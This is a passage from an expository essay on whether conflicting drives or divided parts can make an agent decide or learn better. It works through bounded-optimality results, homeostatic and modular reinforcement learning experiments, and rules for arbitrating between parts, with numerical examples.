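The food part's threshold in the first design also strengthens the worry about desires. The part should signal at 3 because the other part will block any meal with a danger of 5 or 6, and the remaining dangers average 2.5, so a meal worth 3 is worth having on average. We could describe the food part as a selfish agent that wants any meal worth more than 2.5, or as a loyal agent that wants what is best for the animal but has only half the information, like the guide who trusts the tracks in the snow while his colleague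 trusts the map. Both descriptions fit every signal it will send. The rewiring test would distinguish them if the part had a settled response to learning D, but it has none, because the limit prevents it from learning D.

The result depends heavily on which limit we choose. If one part could see both quantities, it could compare them and send the answer down a single wire, and the animal would gain 0.97 with no internal opposition. A limit on the number of parts therefore favours a unitary agent, while a limit on what each part can see favours a divided one. Real animals start with information in different places, since eyes detect a hawk and other organs detect low blood sugar, but their brains bring a lot of it together. Biologists would have to determine how much is practical to bring together, and the answer may differ from one decision to another.

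The conflict is a by-product, at least in the two-wire animal. If one part could compare F and D exactly, with no loss elsewhere, the conflict would disappear and the average gain would rise from 0.89 to 0.97.

### Mistakes in the best available design

The first two-wire design gets three combinations wrong. The animal passes up a worthwhile meal when F is 2 and D is 1, runs away from one when F is 6 and D is 5, and eats but ends up worse off when F is 3 and D is 4. It will repeat these mistakes all its life, even though its senses picked up everything it needed to avoid them.

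Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, mathematically defined systematic mistakes as errors that are repeatable and predictable within a given organism and don't come from uncertainty or a lack of information. The paper models networks made of many components, as a brain is made of many neurons. For almost all behavioural tasks, and across a wide range of limits on the network's complexity, the best possible decision-maker within the limit makes systematic mistakes. They took this result and the available evidence to suggest that violations of rationality in people and animals are consistent with natural selection.

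"Almost all" may sound extravagant, but a rough count makes it believable. Suppose an animal has 20 senses that each register yes or no, and it has to choose between two actions. It can meet $2^{20}$ different situations, or about a million. A task specifies the right action in each situation, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible tasks. Now suppose its brain has 10,000 simple gates, each of which turns two signals into one. There are 16 kinds of gate, and every input can come from any of the 20 senses or 10,000 gates, as can the final output. The number of different brains is therefore at most

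$$16^{10{,}000}\times 10{,}020^{20{,}001}\approx 2^{306{,}000}.$$

Each brain performs only one task perfectly, so fewer than one task in $2^{700{,}000}$ has a perfect brain. For every other task, even the best brain of this size gets at least one situation wrong every time it arises.

This count gives equal weight to every possible task, which limits what we can conclude about animals. In a typical possible task, the right action would change haphazardly with every detail. A berry might be safe at noon, deadly if a bird were singing, and safe again if the wind had also dropped. The tasks that animals face are more orderly, since a closer hawk is generally more dangerous than a distant one. A small circuit may do such tasks very well even though it fails at almost all possible tasks.

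Systematic mistakes also don't require conflict. Suppose an animal's only aim is to eat ripe berries, which are either red or soft but not both. Berries that are neither are unripe, and berries that are both are rotten. The animal senses colour and softness accurately, but its brain is a single unit that adds up weighted signals and fires when the sum passes a threshold. No choice of weights gets all four kinds of berry right. If the unit fires for anything red or soft, the animal gets three kinds right but eats every rotten berry it finds, although it has no second aim and no second part to disagree with. The animal that compares F and D exactly has opposed parts but never makes a mistake.

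### When consistency costs too much

Limits on computation also make it less reasonable to require complete and transitive preferences, even of someone with just one aim. A hiker choosing which of 40 things to put in her rucksack has about a trillion possible selections, and about $6\times10^{23}$ pairs of selections to compare. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* argues that in most decisions it is implausible to assume that people have, or could construct, complete and transitive preferences over everything they might do.

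If the hiker gives each item a value, she can compare any two selections by adding up the values of their items, so she doesn't need to judge every pair separately. But she still has to find the best selection she can carry. This is the knapsack problem, and no known method always solves it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of items. Many economic decisions have a similar structure or contain a knapsack problem.

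Camara (2020), in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, asks what a sensible decision-maker should do when exact optimisation is out of reach. His main example is an insurance company that must accept or reject a contract from each of *n* clients. What each contract pays depends on something uncertain, such as how bad the summer's wildfires are. The company wants to maximise the expected value of

$$\log(\alpha+z_1+z_2+\dots+z_n),$$

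where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and each $z$ is what the company receives from one client, which is negative if it pays out more than it takes in. The logarithm makes the company cautious, because a loss hurts it more than an equal gain helps.

With 50 clients there are more than $10^{15}$ combinations of contracts. Camara calls a procedure tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, a generous standard. He proves that if P ≠ NP, no tractable procedure always maximises the company's expected utility. P ≠ NP is the unproven conjecture that certain hard problems have no fast solution.

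The company could respond by maximising an easier utility function in place of its own. Its choices would then still satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Camara shows that if the company also prefers more money to less and doesn't care about the order in which its clients arrive, the substitute function has to be a sum with a separate term for each client. The company therefore has to judge every contract as if it were the only one, which experimental economists call narrow choice bracketing.

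Some made-up figures show why that is a bad way to run an insurance company. Suppose it has reserves of 20 million, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Contract A earns 12 million in a wet year and loses 7 million in a dry one. With logarithmic utility and equal chances, the company should prefer whichever choice gives the larger product when it multiplies the two possible totals:

| Contracts accepted | Wet year | Dry year | Product |
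|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| A | 32 | 13 | 416 |
| A and a copy of A | 44 | 6 | 264 |
| A and its opposite | 25 | 25 | 625 |

The company should accept A but turn down a copy of it, because holding both would nearly ruin the company in a dry year. It should accept A together with the opposite contract, which loses 7 million in wet years and earns 12 million in dry ones. Taken alone, the copy and the opposite contract look the same, since each offers an even chance of gaining 12 million or losing 7 million. A company that judges contracts separately has to treat them alike, so it gets at least one of the two cases wrong.

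A greedy procedure builds a solution one step at a time, choosing whatever looks best given its earlier choices. Here it would accept A, then add the opposite contract but not the copy. Exact maximisation gives the same result when only two contracts are on offer. With many clients, a greedy procedure will miss some good combinations, but Camara reports that one greedy algorithm always achieves at least half of the best possible expected utility. No tractable procedure that obeys the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of that best possible utility, however small, as the number of clients grows. For each tractable procedure that obeys the axioms, another tractable procedure that violates them does at least as well on every set of contracts, and much better on some large sets.

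The guarantee of one half applies to utility, not money, so it is weaker than it sounds. With logarithmic utility, if the best combination were worth as much as a certain total of a million dollars, half its utility would correspond to only a thousand dollars. The comparison is also between guarantees that must hold for every possible set of contracts, including very awkward ones. A company that seldom faces such sets might do well enough by following the axioms, so a bad worst case doesn't settle whether a procedure is boundedly optimal.

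Still, Camara's result undermines the idea that an agent whose choices violate the axioms must be badly designed. A person whose choices don't fit any utility function may be stupid, or she may be handling a hard problem well. The inconsistent choices that conflicting desires sometimes produce are therefore weaker evidence of a defect.

It doesn't tell us that the desires conflict for a good reason, though. The insurance company wants only one thing, and a single clerk could carry out the greedy procedure. The animal that compares F and D has opposed parts, yet it always maximises a single utility function. A theorem would bear directly on conflict only if it showed that the best tractable procedure divides the work among parts with different aims. Livnat and Pippenger set out to prove something closer to this in 2006.

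### Whether limits can excuse any design

A critic might object that this kind of argument is too easy, because whatever an animal does, someone can invent a limit under which it could have done no better. If it dithers between food and water until it is exhausted, perhaps its brain couldn't support a better mechanism for comparing them. An explanation that would fit any behaviour doesn't explain why the animal behaves this way.

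The complaint is fair when someone chooses the limit after seeing the behaviour. It loses its force if the limit comes from somewhere else, such as a measurement of how much energy a nerve fibre uses, because the theory then makes a prediction that could fail. The two-wire animal shows how specific such a prediction can be. Suppose that instead of having a fixed number of wires, the animal pays a price for each one. The best average gains before paying are:

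| Wires | Average gain | Parts consulted |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | One |
| 2 | 0.89 | Both |
| 3 | 0.92 | Both |
| 4 | 0.97 | Both |

The second wire adds about 0.14. If the burden of each wire is greater than that, the best animal has only one part and no internal conflict. If the burden is smaller, the best animal has two opposed parts. If it is below about 0.04, four wires are worth having, and they are enough for the animal to choose perfectly. A biologist who knew the burden of a wire could therefore predict which animal to expect, and observation could show the prediction to be wrong.

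If each wire takes fewer resources, the mistakes disappear, but even with four wires the food part still pushes for eating and the danger part still pushes for fleeing. To explain a particular animal's conflict by its limits, someone would have to show that bringing the two kinds of information together would take too many resources, not merely that the animal had a small brain.

Internal conflict also doesn't show that a brain is well designed, since both optimal and bad brains can contain parts that disagree. Natural selection works only with the variations that arise, so an animal may have an arrangement that was never the best available. To show that the animal that dithers until it is exhausted is well designed, we would have to compare it with other animals it could have been.

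Even the best available design can produce mistakes. When F is 6 and D is 5, the two-wire animal flees from a meal worth having. Its procedure is as good as any that two wires allow, but fleeing is still a mistake, and a good procedure doesn't make it a good choice. Calling the animal "rationally irrational" confuses the judgement of the procedure with the judgement of the choice. Similarly, the chess player with one minute per move may have used it perfectly and still missed a win.

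The excuse is also weaker for people than for the invented animal, because people can sometimes notice that a rule has gone wrong. Suppose a woman never lends money to friends because she doesn't want to work out who will pay her back. That may be the best rule for someone with little time and a poor memory for faces. But suppose her most reliable friend asks for ten pounds, and she already knows he will return it tomorrow. If she wants to help him and refuses only because of the rule, she can't blame her refusal on the effort of working out whether he will repay her.

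## Whether separate drives learn better than a single objective

The two-wire animal never had to learn anything, because its designer fixed its thresholds in advance, but real animals have to learn where food is and which places are dangerous. A design that chooses perfectly once it knows its surroundings may be slow to learn about them. So even an animal that had the resources to weigh all its needs in one place might learn faster with a separate learner for each need.

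A single learner combines all the needs into one reward before it learns, then estimates action values for that reward. Separate learners each estimate action values for the reward from one need, and the animal combines those values only when it has to act. The learners will often favour different actions, so an animal built this way is in internal conflict much of the time.

### One reward from several needs

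Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how a single learner could serve several needs. They wanted to connect two theories of animal behaviour. One describes how animals keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a target, but doesn't explain how a hungry animal learns a complicated way of getting food. The other, reinforcement learning, explains how animals learn to obtain rewards, but not why anything is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its targets.

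They measure the distance from all the targets with one number, the overall drive:

$$D=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_i$ is the current level of one internal quantity, $h_i^*$ is its target, and the exponents $n$ and $m$ control how quickly the drive grows as the levels move away from their targets. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose the targets for water and food are both 5, the animal's water is at 4 and its food is at 3, and the exponents are 4 and 2. The drive is $\sqrt{1^4+2^4}=\sqrt{17}\approx4.12$. If a meal raises the food level to 4, the drive falls to $\sqrt{1^4+1^4}\approx1.41$, so the reward for the meal is about 2.71.

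The same amount of food is worth more to a hungrier animal. If the food level had been 1, raising it to 2 would have earned about 6.98. Food is worth less when another need is more urgent. With water at 2 instead of 4, the meal that earned 2.71 would earn 0.79. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that fit this pattern, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

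They also prove that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as close as it can to its targets over time, provided it discounts the future. If time passes in steps, a little algebra shows why:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The left side is the total discounted reward. The animal can't change its starting drive, $D_0$, so it gets the most reward by keeping later drives low, especially the ones that come soon.

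Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the animal's drive at the start and at the finish. Suppose one animal's drive falls from 4 to 1 at once and stays there for two more steps, while another's jumps from 4 to 9, stays at 9, and then falls to 1. Both earn 3. With discounting at $\gamma=0.9$, the first animal still earns 3 but the second earns only $-5+0.81\times8=1.48$. An animal that didn't discount would have no reason to avoid the second course, even if a drive of 9 nearly killed it.

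Animals don't always respond to what a meal or drink does for their bodies. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to their mouths. They showed no interest in a key that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs, although it would have relieved their thirst just as well. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much the drive will fall, and bases reward on that estimate. This would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. On this account, reward matches bodily stability only if the estimates are right on average.

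An animal with this kind of reward has several needs but is still a unitary agent.

### The 2022 experiment

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested whether an animal would do better if it kept its needs separate for longer. They used the same formula with exponents of 4 and 2, but rewarded each learner based only on its own level. In the earlier example, the meal gives the water learner no reward and the food learner a reward of $\sqrt{2^4}-\sqrt{1^4}=3$, however thirsty the animal is.

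The simulated animal lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. It could see how much of each resource was on its own square and the eight squares around it, and it could sense its internal level of each resource. At each step it moved one square, gained the resources there, and lost 0.004 from every level. The resources never ran out, but while the animal stood on the best square for one of them, its other three levels fell. All four levels started at 0.5, and the target for each was 5. The animal had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

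The single learner was a neural network that estimated the value of each move. The separate learners were four smaller networks, one for each resource, and the animal added up their values to choose its move. Dulberg and colleagues gave each design a total of about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Every network received all the inputs.

Both designs made some moves at random to discover new places. Every move was random at first, and the share then fell to 1% over a period that the experimenters varied from one step to 10,000. The single learner did better when this period was longer. The separate learners did well at every length, and with a one-step period they matched or beat the best single learners.

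Random exploration can kill an animal. Keramati and Gutkin studied this risk in a simulated animal that knew nothing about its one need and started 30 units from the target. In a million trials, it never got more than 40 units away. A long run of steps in the wrong direction was unlikely, and the animal became less willing to repeat a step that had made things worse. So a single learner that explores at random won't necessarily kill itself, but an animal that learned as well with almost no random moves would still avoid a good deal of risk and wasted effort.

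In their other test, Dulberg and colleagues phased out the random moves over 5,000 steps and tracked the four levels throughout the animal's life. The separate learners brought the levels under control sooner, while the single learner overshot its targets before settling. At step 15,000, they fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither design had encountered. The separate learners kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner lost control of them and showed no clear recovery.

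The group followed this with a larger set of simulations in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, published in 2023 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The separate learners again explored without being told to, and they coped better when the environment itself changed. They also kept their levels near the targets as the number of needs grew. In 2022 Dulberg and colleagues had predicted that their design's advantages would grow with the number of needs, because each additional need multiplies the number of situations a single learner has to understand.

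### How separate learners could gain an advantage

One explanation is that the learners explore for one another. Suppose the food learner has found a good corner and the food level is now close to its target. More food would bring little reward, so the food learner has little preference between moves. The water level has been falling, so the water learner has strong preferences, and the animal goes looking for water. On the way it crosses squares that the food learner would not have chosen, and if one of them has food, the food learner learns that food is there.

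This works because the networks use Q-learning, which can estimate the value of the best actions from experience of other actions, so the food learner doesn't have to be in control to learn where the food is. Dulberg and colleagues proposed this account of exploration in 2022, and the analysis in the 2023 study supported it.

A single learner also has a reason to leave the food when it gets thirsty, since water then earns it a bigger reward. So separate learners must do better because, early in life, before a learner has worked out what to do at each combination of levels, their disagreement produces a more useful variety of moves than chance does.

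The other explanation is that each separate learner has less to learn. For example, if an animal could be on any of 100 squares and had four levels, each with ten possible values, a single learner that treated every combination as a different situation would have to learn about $100\times10^4$, or one million, situations. If each separate learner considered only the animal's position and one level, it would face $100\times10=1{,}000$ situations, and the four together would face 4,000.

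*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* uses this kind of division. Each part has its own description of the situation, its own reward and its own discount rate. The parts share only the actions, because they belong to one body. A part that avoids obstacles needs the location of an obstacle but not the walker's destination, and it can apply what it has learned to each of several similar obstacles.

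A food learner with only 1,000 situations to cover learns quickly, but some of what it learns is wrong. It has no information about the animal's thirst, so it can't predict whether the water learner is about to pull the animal away. It may therefore put a high value on walking towards a distant meal that the animal will never reach.

In the 2022 experiment, each separate learner had as many inputs as the single learner, including all four levels, but it could learn to ignore most of them. This could help explain what happened when the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20. A network that had learned to ignore that level wouldn't respond to an unusual value, while the single learner had to account for all four.

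These explanations have different implications for internal conflict. If the learners explore for one another, their disagreement produces some of the benefit, which would support the claim that conflict is useful in itself. If each has less to learn, the disagreement is a by-product of a good way to divide the work.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Dulberg and colleagues took some care over the single learner. They checked that it could hold its levels near a range of targets, and chose the discount factor that suited it best, which was 0.5. They then gave the separate learners the same value, so if the tuning favoured either design, it favoured the one that lost. (A factor of 0.5 makes both designs very short-sighted, since a reward five steps further away counts for only about 3% as much.)

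The two designs were pursuing slightly different goals, though. The meal earned the single learner 2.71, while the separate learners earned 3 between them. The difference looks trivial, but it can change which situation is better. The experiment measured success in a third way, by adding up how far each level was from its target. For two needs, the three measures can disagree like this:

| Levels (target 5) | Single learner's drive | Sum of separate drives | Total distance from targets |
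|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 and 3 | 5.66 | 8.00 | 4.0 |
| 4 and 2.5 | 6.33 | 7.25 | 3.5 |

Lower numbers are better in every column. The single learner's reward favours having both levels at 3, because its formula penalises large shortfalls heavily. The separate learners' combined goal and the measure of success both favour levels of 4 and 2.5. A single learner could therefore maximise its reward and still get a worse score.

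The disturbance raises a more serious doubt. Once the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, it was 15 away from its target, and $15^4$ is 50,625. That number dominates the sum under the square root. Suppose the other two levels are on target and the animal raises its food from 3 to 4. If the fourth level is also on target, this earns the single learner 3. With the fourth level stuck at 20, it earns

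$$\sqrt{50{,}625+16}-\sqrt{50{,}625+1}\approx0.03,$$

which is about ninety times less. The separate food learner earns 3 in both cases.

So the disturbance almost wiped out the single learner's reward for looking after the other three needs, as well as exposing it to an unfamiliar number. Shrinking all the rewards needn't change which move is best, but errors in a network's estimates matter more when the true differences between moves are tiny. The single learner may have failed because of its reward formula, and a different formula might have prevented this. For example, if its reward were the sum of the four separate rewards, it would still earn 3 for the meal.

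Training one network on that sum would be the most informative addition to the experiment, because both designs would then have the same goal. If the single learner still did worse, the formula could not be the cause.

Another control would train each of four networks on the whole reward and add up their values. Networks that start with different random settings make different errors, and adding their estimates may cancel some out. If this group did as well as the four specialists, the benefit would come from having several networks, and neither the division of the reward nor the conflict would matter much.

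The single learner explored by making random moves that became rarer on a fixed schedule, and this also limits what we can conclude. Dulberg and colleagues mention more sophisticated methods, such as giving a learner a bonus for exploring, but they didn't compare their design with these. They showed that conflict between learners can replace carefully tuned random exploration, but a single learner with a good exploration bonus might not need the conflict.

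### Gains from division without competing needs

Placing all four resources in the same corner of the grid would help separate the two explanations. The learners would then mostly recommend the same moves, leaving little conflict for the animal to benefit from. If the separate learners lost their advantage in exploration, that would suggest the advantage came from their disagreement. If they still learned faster, the smaller learning problem would be a better explanation.

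Work on agents with only one aim suggests that dividing a problem can help by itself. In 2017, Harm van Seijen and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets while avoiding ghosts. They split the reward into components and trained a separate value function for each, and the agent scored higher than human players. They argued that each component's values are easier to learn because they usually depend on only a few features of the game.

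A Ms. Pac-Man player who only wants points doesn't have competing needs. But the parts of a divided learner playing the game can still favor different directions, such as when the nearest pellets lie towards a ghost. The game therefore shows that a divided learner can do well without separate needs, but it doesn't show that the learner can do well without disagreement among its parts.

*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, from 2024, comes closer to removing the disagreement between parts. It compares modular and undivided networks on navigation tasks in which an agent must judge its position from what it sees and from the expected effects of its own movements. The modular agents were better at working out which source to trust. The undivided agents had to train ten times as long to learn this and still performed worse in unfamiliar conditions. The modules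 divided up the work of navigating, and their advantage didn't depend on having competing drives, such as one for food and another for water.

A single learner can also manage more than one need. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a single agent with two internal needs that continued to explore and forage for what it needed to keep its body in balance. This counts against any suggestion that an animal with several needs must have several learners. It is consistent with the results of Dulberg and colleagues, who used four needs and also found that a single learner could keep its levels near their targets in an undisturbed world.

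The evidence that dividing the problem helps learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that conflict does. Separate learners did better in simulations by one research group, and modules also helped agents that had only one aim. It is plausible that disagreement itself also helps, and the 2023 analysis supports this, but the difference in rewards and the simple exploration method allow other explanations of the 2022 results.

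These grid simulations are also limited evidence about human psychology. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that separate learners might provide a mathematical account of the inner conflicts that followers of Freud described, and the 2023 study suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long seemed to consist of "multiple selves". The simulations make these ideas more credible by showing that such a design can work, but they don't establish whether human brains use it. People might have become divided for other reasons, or only seem divided.

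### Whether one reward can express the same needs

Apart from any gain in speed, separate learners would have an advantage if they could pursue goals that a single learner can't. Many reinforcement learning researchers accept the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can express any goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward. In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues proved exactly which preferences can be expressed this way.

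The agent's preferences between possible futures must satisfy the four axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and an axiom about time. Under the axiom about time, putting the same step before two different futures must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor that doesn't depend on the futures. For example, if one future is worth 10 more than another and the factor for taking a drink is 0.9, then taking a drink and having the better future must be worth 9 more than taking a drink and having the worse one. This allows the drink to have its own reward, whatever happens next.

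Having several needs doesn't violate any of these axioms. Keramati and Gutkin's animal can be hungry, thirsty and cold, and one reward still represents everything it is trying to do. The reward can also make the animal cautious. Suppose it has only one unmet need, 2 units from the target, and the exponents are 4 and 2. A meal certain to provide 1 unit gives a reward of $4-1=3$. A meal with an even chance of providing 2 units or nothing provides the same amount on average, but its expected reward is only $\tfrac12\times4=2$, so the animal takes the certain meal.

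Some agents do violate the axioms. The teacher who can't rank his two jobs violates completeness, but giving each of his values a separate learner wouldn't produce a ranking.

Separate learners don't overcome the limits of a single reward if the animal only adds up their values. Suppose that every learner correctly predicts the rewards it will receive under the same plan. Then adding their predictions gives

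$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i Q_i(s,a),$$

which is just the value of the plan to a single learner whose reward is the sum of theirs. The separate learners may reach good estimates sooner, but anything they can want together, one learner could also want.

Keeping the values apart helps when priorities change. Dulberg and colleagues point out that combining rewards in advance may be unwise if the importance of each objective is unknown or varies. If water became twice as important, an animal with separate learners could double the water learner's values and immediately get a reasonable guide to action. A single learner has only the total, so it would have to relearn its values unless it had practised with different priorities. Dulberg and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether the brain measures everything in a common currency.

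### A limit on risk

A limit is harder to express as a reward. Suppose a small animal must choose each morning between foraging, which yields 10 units of food but carries a 0.2 chance of an attack, and hiding, which yields no food and carries no risk. The animal prefers any plan with an average risk of at most 0.1 a day to any plan that exceeds that limit. Among the plans within the limit, it prefers the one that yields the most food.

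If it forages on a fraction $p$ of its days, it gets an average of $10p$ units of food a day at an average risk of $0.2p$. Its best plan is to forage on half of its days, which gives it an average of 5 units a day at an average risk of 0.1, the most it is allowed.

Now suppose a designer tries to produce this behaviour by charging the animal a fixed price $\lambda$ for risk. The average reward for foraging on a fraction $p$ of its days is

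$$p(10-0.2\lambda).$$

Foraging every day is best if the penalty is below 50, and hiding every day is best if it is above 50. At exactly 50, every mixture of foraging and hiding earns the same. Foraging half the time is then among the best plans, but so is foraging every day, which breaks the limit. No fixed penalty makes foraging half the time the only best plan.

The animal's preferences violate independence. It prefers hiding every day to foraging every day, because foraging every day breaks the limit. If it tossed a coin each morning and hid whenever the coin came up heads, the first plan would still be to hide every day, but the second would become foraging on about half the days. Independence requires its preference to stay the same, so it should prefer hiding every day to foraging on half of them. But it prefers foraging on half, since this gives it food and stays within the limit.

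A single reward can still produce the right behaviour if it takes account of recent history. Suppose the animal remembers what it did the day before. The designer could give it 10 for foraging after a day of hiding and take away 10 for foraging two days in a row. Foraging on alternate days would then earn an average of 5 a day, more than any other pattern, and its average risk would be 0.1. The fixed penalty failed because it depended only on what the animal did that day. Including the previous day solves this problem but gives the learner more situations to learn about.

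Dividing the animal into a food learner and a danger learner doesn't solve the problem if the animal then adds their values. The food learner would give foraging 10 and the danger learner would subtract some multiple of 0.2, which is the same as applying a fixed penalty for danger. The danger learner would have to influence the choice in another way, for example by blocking further foraging once the animal had used up its allowance.

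Natural selection also seems unlikely to give an animal this kind of limit, since food and danger both affect how many offspring it leaves. If an attack did as much harm as losing 30 units of food, foraging would be worth $10-0.2\times30=4$ units a day, and an animal that hid half the time would miss worthwhile chances to feed. If an attack did as much harm as losing 60 units, foraging would mean a net loss of 2 units a day, and the animal should never go out. A fixed limit makes more sense for someone like a building site manager, who may be unable to put a value on an accident but can still set a maximum number.

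## How disagreements between parts are settled

A body can carry out only one of the actions its parts recommend, so a divided agent needs arbitration, a rule or process that turns the recommendations into one action. The simulated animals in the Dulberg studies added up their learners' values. Other rules would have made them behave differently, even with the same learners.

### Adding the values or obeying the strongest part

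Suppose a hungry and thirsty animal can go left to a rich patch of food, right to a stream, or straight ahead to some watery fruit. Each part gives every direction an action value:

| | Left | Ahead | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Food part | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Water part | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Sum | 10 | 13 | 8 |

If the animal adds the two parts' values for each option, it goes ahead to the fruit. If it follows the part with the highest single value, it goes left, because the food part's 10 is higher than the water part's 8. The second rule can never lead it to the fruit, because neither part gives the fruit its highest value.

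One way to decide which part is strongest is W-learning, which Mark Humphrys introduced in 1995. The part that would lose the most if another part chose the action wins. The food part would lose 10 if the animal went right and the water part would lose 8 if it went left, so the food part still wins. But suppose the food part's values for the three directions were 10, 9 and 9. It would then lose only 1 if the animal went right, so the water part would win even though the food part still had the highest single value.

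A more cautious rule judges each action by the lowest value that any part gives it. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares this rule with adding the parts' values. Here the animal chooses the fruit under either rule, but if the food on the left were worth 20, it would go left under adding and still go ahead under the cautious rule. Caution makes sense for avoiding collisions, because a manoeuvre that is safe for four pedestrians but fatal to a fifth is a bad one. According to the paper, the choice of rule can greatly affect performance, and no such rule guarantees the best behaviour.

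Letting one part take control at a time has practical advantages. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, describe a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. The robot's program has a part for each hungry cat, and the parts bid for control. The highest bidder steers the robot for a fixed number of steps. If a cat wanders off, the program can drop that cat's part, and an observer can always tell which cat the robot is pursuing. They trained the system on a simulated grid with seven cats, tested it with up to 14, and report that it did much better than single networks trained on a combined reward.

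Arbitration is unusually easy with the cats. Feeding any of them earns the same reward, and all the parts use copies of one network, so the parts' bids are in the same units. Bids from hunger and thirst don't start out in the same units.

### Planning for choices that another part will make

Adding the parts' values works only if those values are right, and a part can misjudge an action by ignoring the other parts. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents built from subagents that each have their own reward and learn separately. Every subagent sends its value for each available action to a central arbitrator, which chooses the action with the highest sum. They showed that whether this works depends on how the subagents learn. If the subagents use Q-learning, each one values an action as if it will choose all the agent's later actions,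 and the agent as a whole behaves suboptimally.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how badly this can go. The numbers here are added for illustration. Food worth 6 lies one step to the left, and water worth 5 lies one step to the right. Reaching either ends the outing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The food part assumes that if the animal waits, it will go left on the next step, so it values waiting at $0.9\times6=5.4$. The water part assumes the animal will go right on the next step, so its value for waiting is $0.9\times5=4.5$.

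| | Left | Wait | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Food part | 6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Water part | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Sum | 6 | 9.9 | 5 |

So the animal waits. The values are the same on the next step, so it waits again and never eats or drinks. Each part's estimate of what it could get if it were in control is correct, but they can't both control the next step. Russell and Zimdars called this the illusion of control, according to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

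Laroche and colleagues compare the animal to Buridan's ass but point out that its options aren't equally good. Going left is better than going right, and both are better than waiting for ever. The animal mistakenly ranks waiting above both, so a rule for breaking ties wouldn't help.

Each part can correct this by learning from what the animal actually does next, using a method called Sarsa. Russell and Zimdars showed that subagents using Sarsa can together reach the best overall policy. In the example, the animal waits twice in a row, so the food part lowers its value for waiting to $0.9\times5.4=4.86$, and the water part lowers its own to $0.9\times4.5=4.05$. If every update replaces the old value completely, the sum falls from 9.9 to 8.91 after one update and to about 5.85 after five. That is less than 6, so the animal goes left. From then on, waiting leads to food and never to water, so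 the food part values waiting at 5.4, the water part values it at 0, and left remains the best choice.

Laroche and colleagues proved that if every part sees the whole situation, this way of learning is equivalent to one learner estimating the value of the total reward. That removes the illusion but loses one advantage of separate learners, that each can ignore most of the situation. If the parts ignore some of it, there is no general guarantee that their value estimates will settle, because what each part experiences depends on what the others are still learning.

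Q-learning's false assumption also has a benefit, since it let the learners in the Dulberg studies explore for one another. Those animals were also very short-sighted, which probably protected them. With the studies' discount factor of 0.5, the two parts in the example would together value waiting at 5.5, and the animal would go left at once.

### When the parts use different scales

As with the diner's health scores, rescaling one part's values can change the choice. If we multiply the water part's values in the first table by four, the sums become 10, 31 and 32, and the animal goes right instead of ahead, although neither its thirst nor the stream has changed. If the animal instead takes the action with the highest single value from any part, doubling the water part's values is enough to change its choice.

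Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the size of one part's rewards affects a simulated rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit added the values of a food part and a wolf part. When they multiplied the wolf part's rewards by ten, the rabbit settled at a lower score because it gave too little weight to food. A designer who wants one part always to take priority faces the opposite problem. According to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, a low-priority part with large enough rewards can still outweigh a high-priority one when the agent adds the two parts' rewards.

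In 2006, Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas used Arrow's theorem to prove that no arbitration rule is ideal in general. Simpkins and Isbell explain that with three or more actions, no rule can both satisfy Arrow's conditions (unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship) and give the same answer when one part's values are multiplied by a constant.

This added requirement is reasonable when different programmers wrote the parts and chose their own units, but much less so for an animal whose parts all measure how an action affects its number of offspring. In the animal, multiplying one part's values would make them false, and a good rule should respond differently to false values. The theorem therefore applies most strongly to agents whose parts share no unit.

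Bhat and his colleagues suggested giving up non-dictatorship and appointing a "benevolent dictator", an arbitrator with its own goal. Simpkins and Isbell built one for the rabbit. It receives 1 when the rabbit eats, 0.5 for each step on which the rabbit avoids the wolf without eating, and 0 when the wolf catches it. The arbitrator learns from experience which part to follow in each situation, usually the wolf part when the wolf is close and the food part when it isn't. Multiplying the wolf part's rewards by ten did no harm, because the arbitrator never uses the parts' values.

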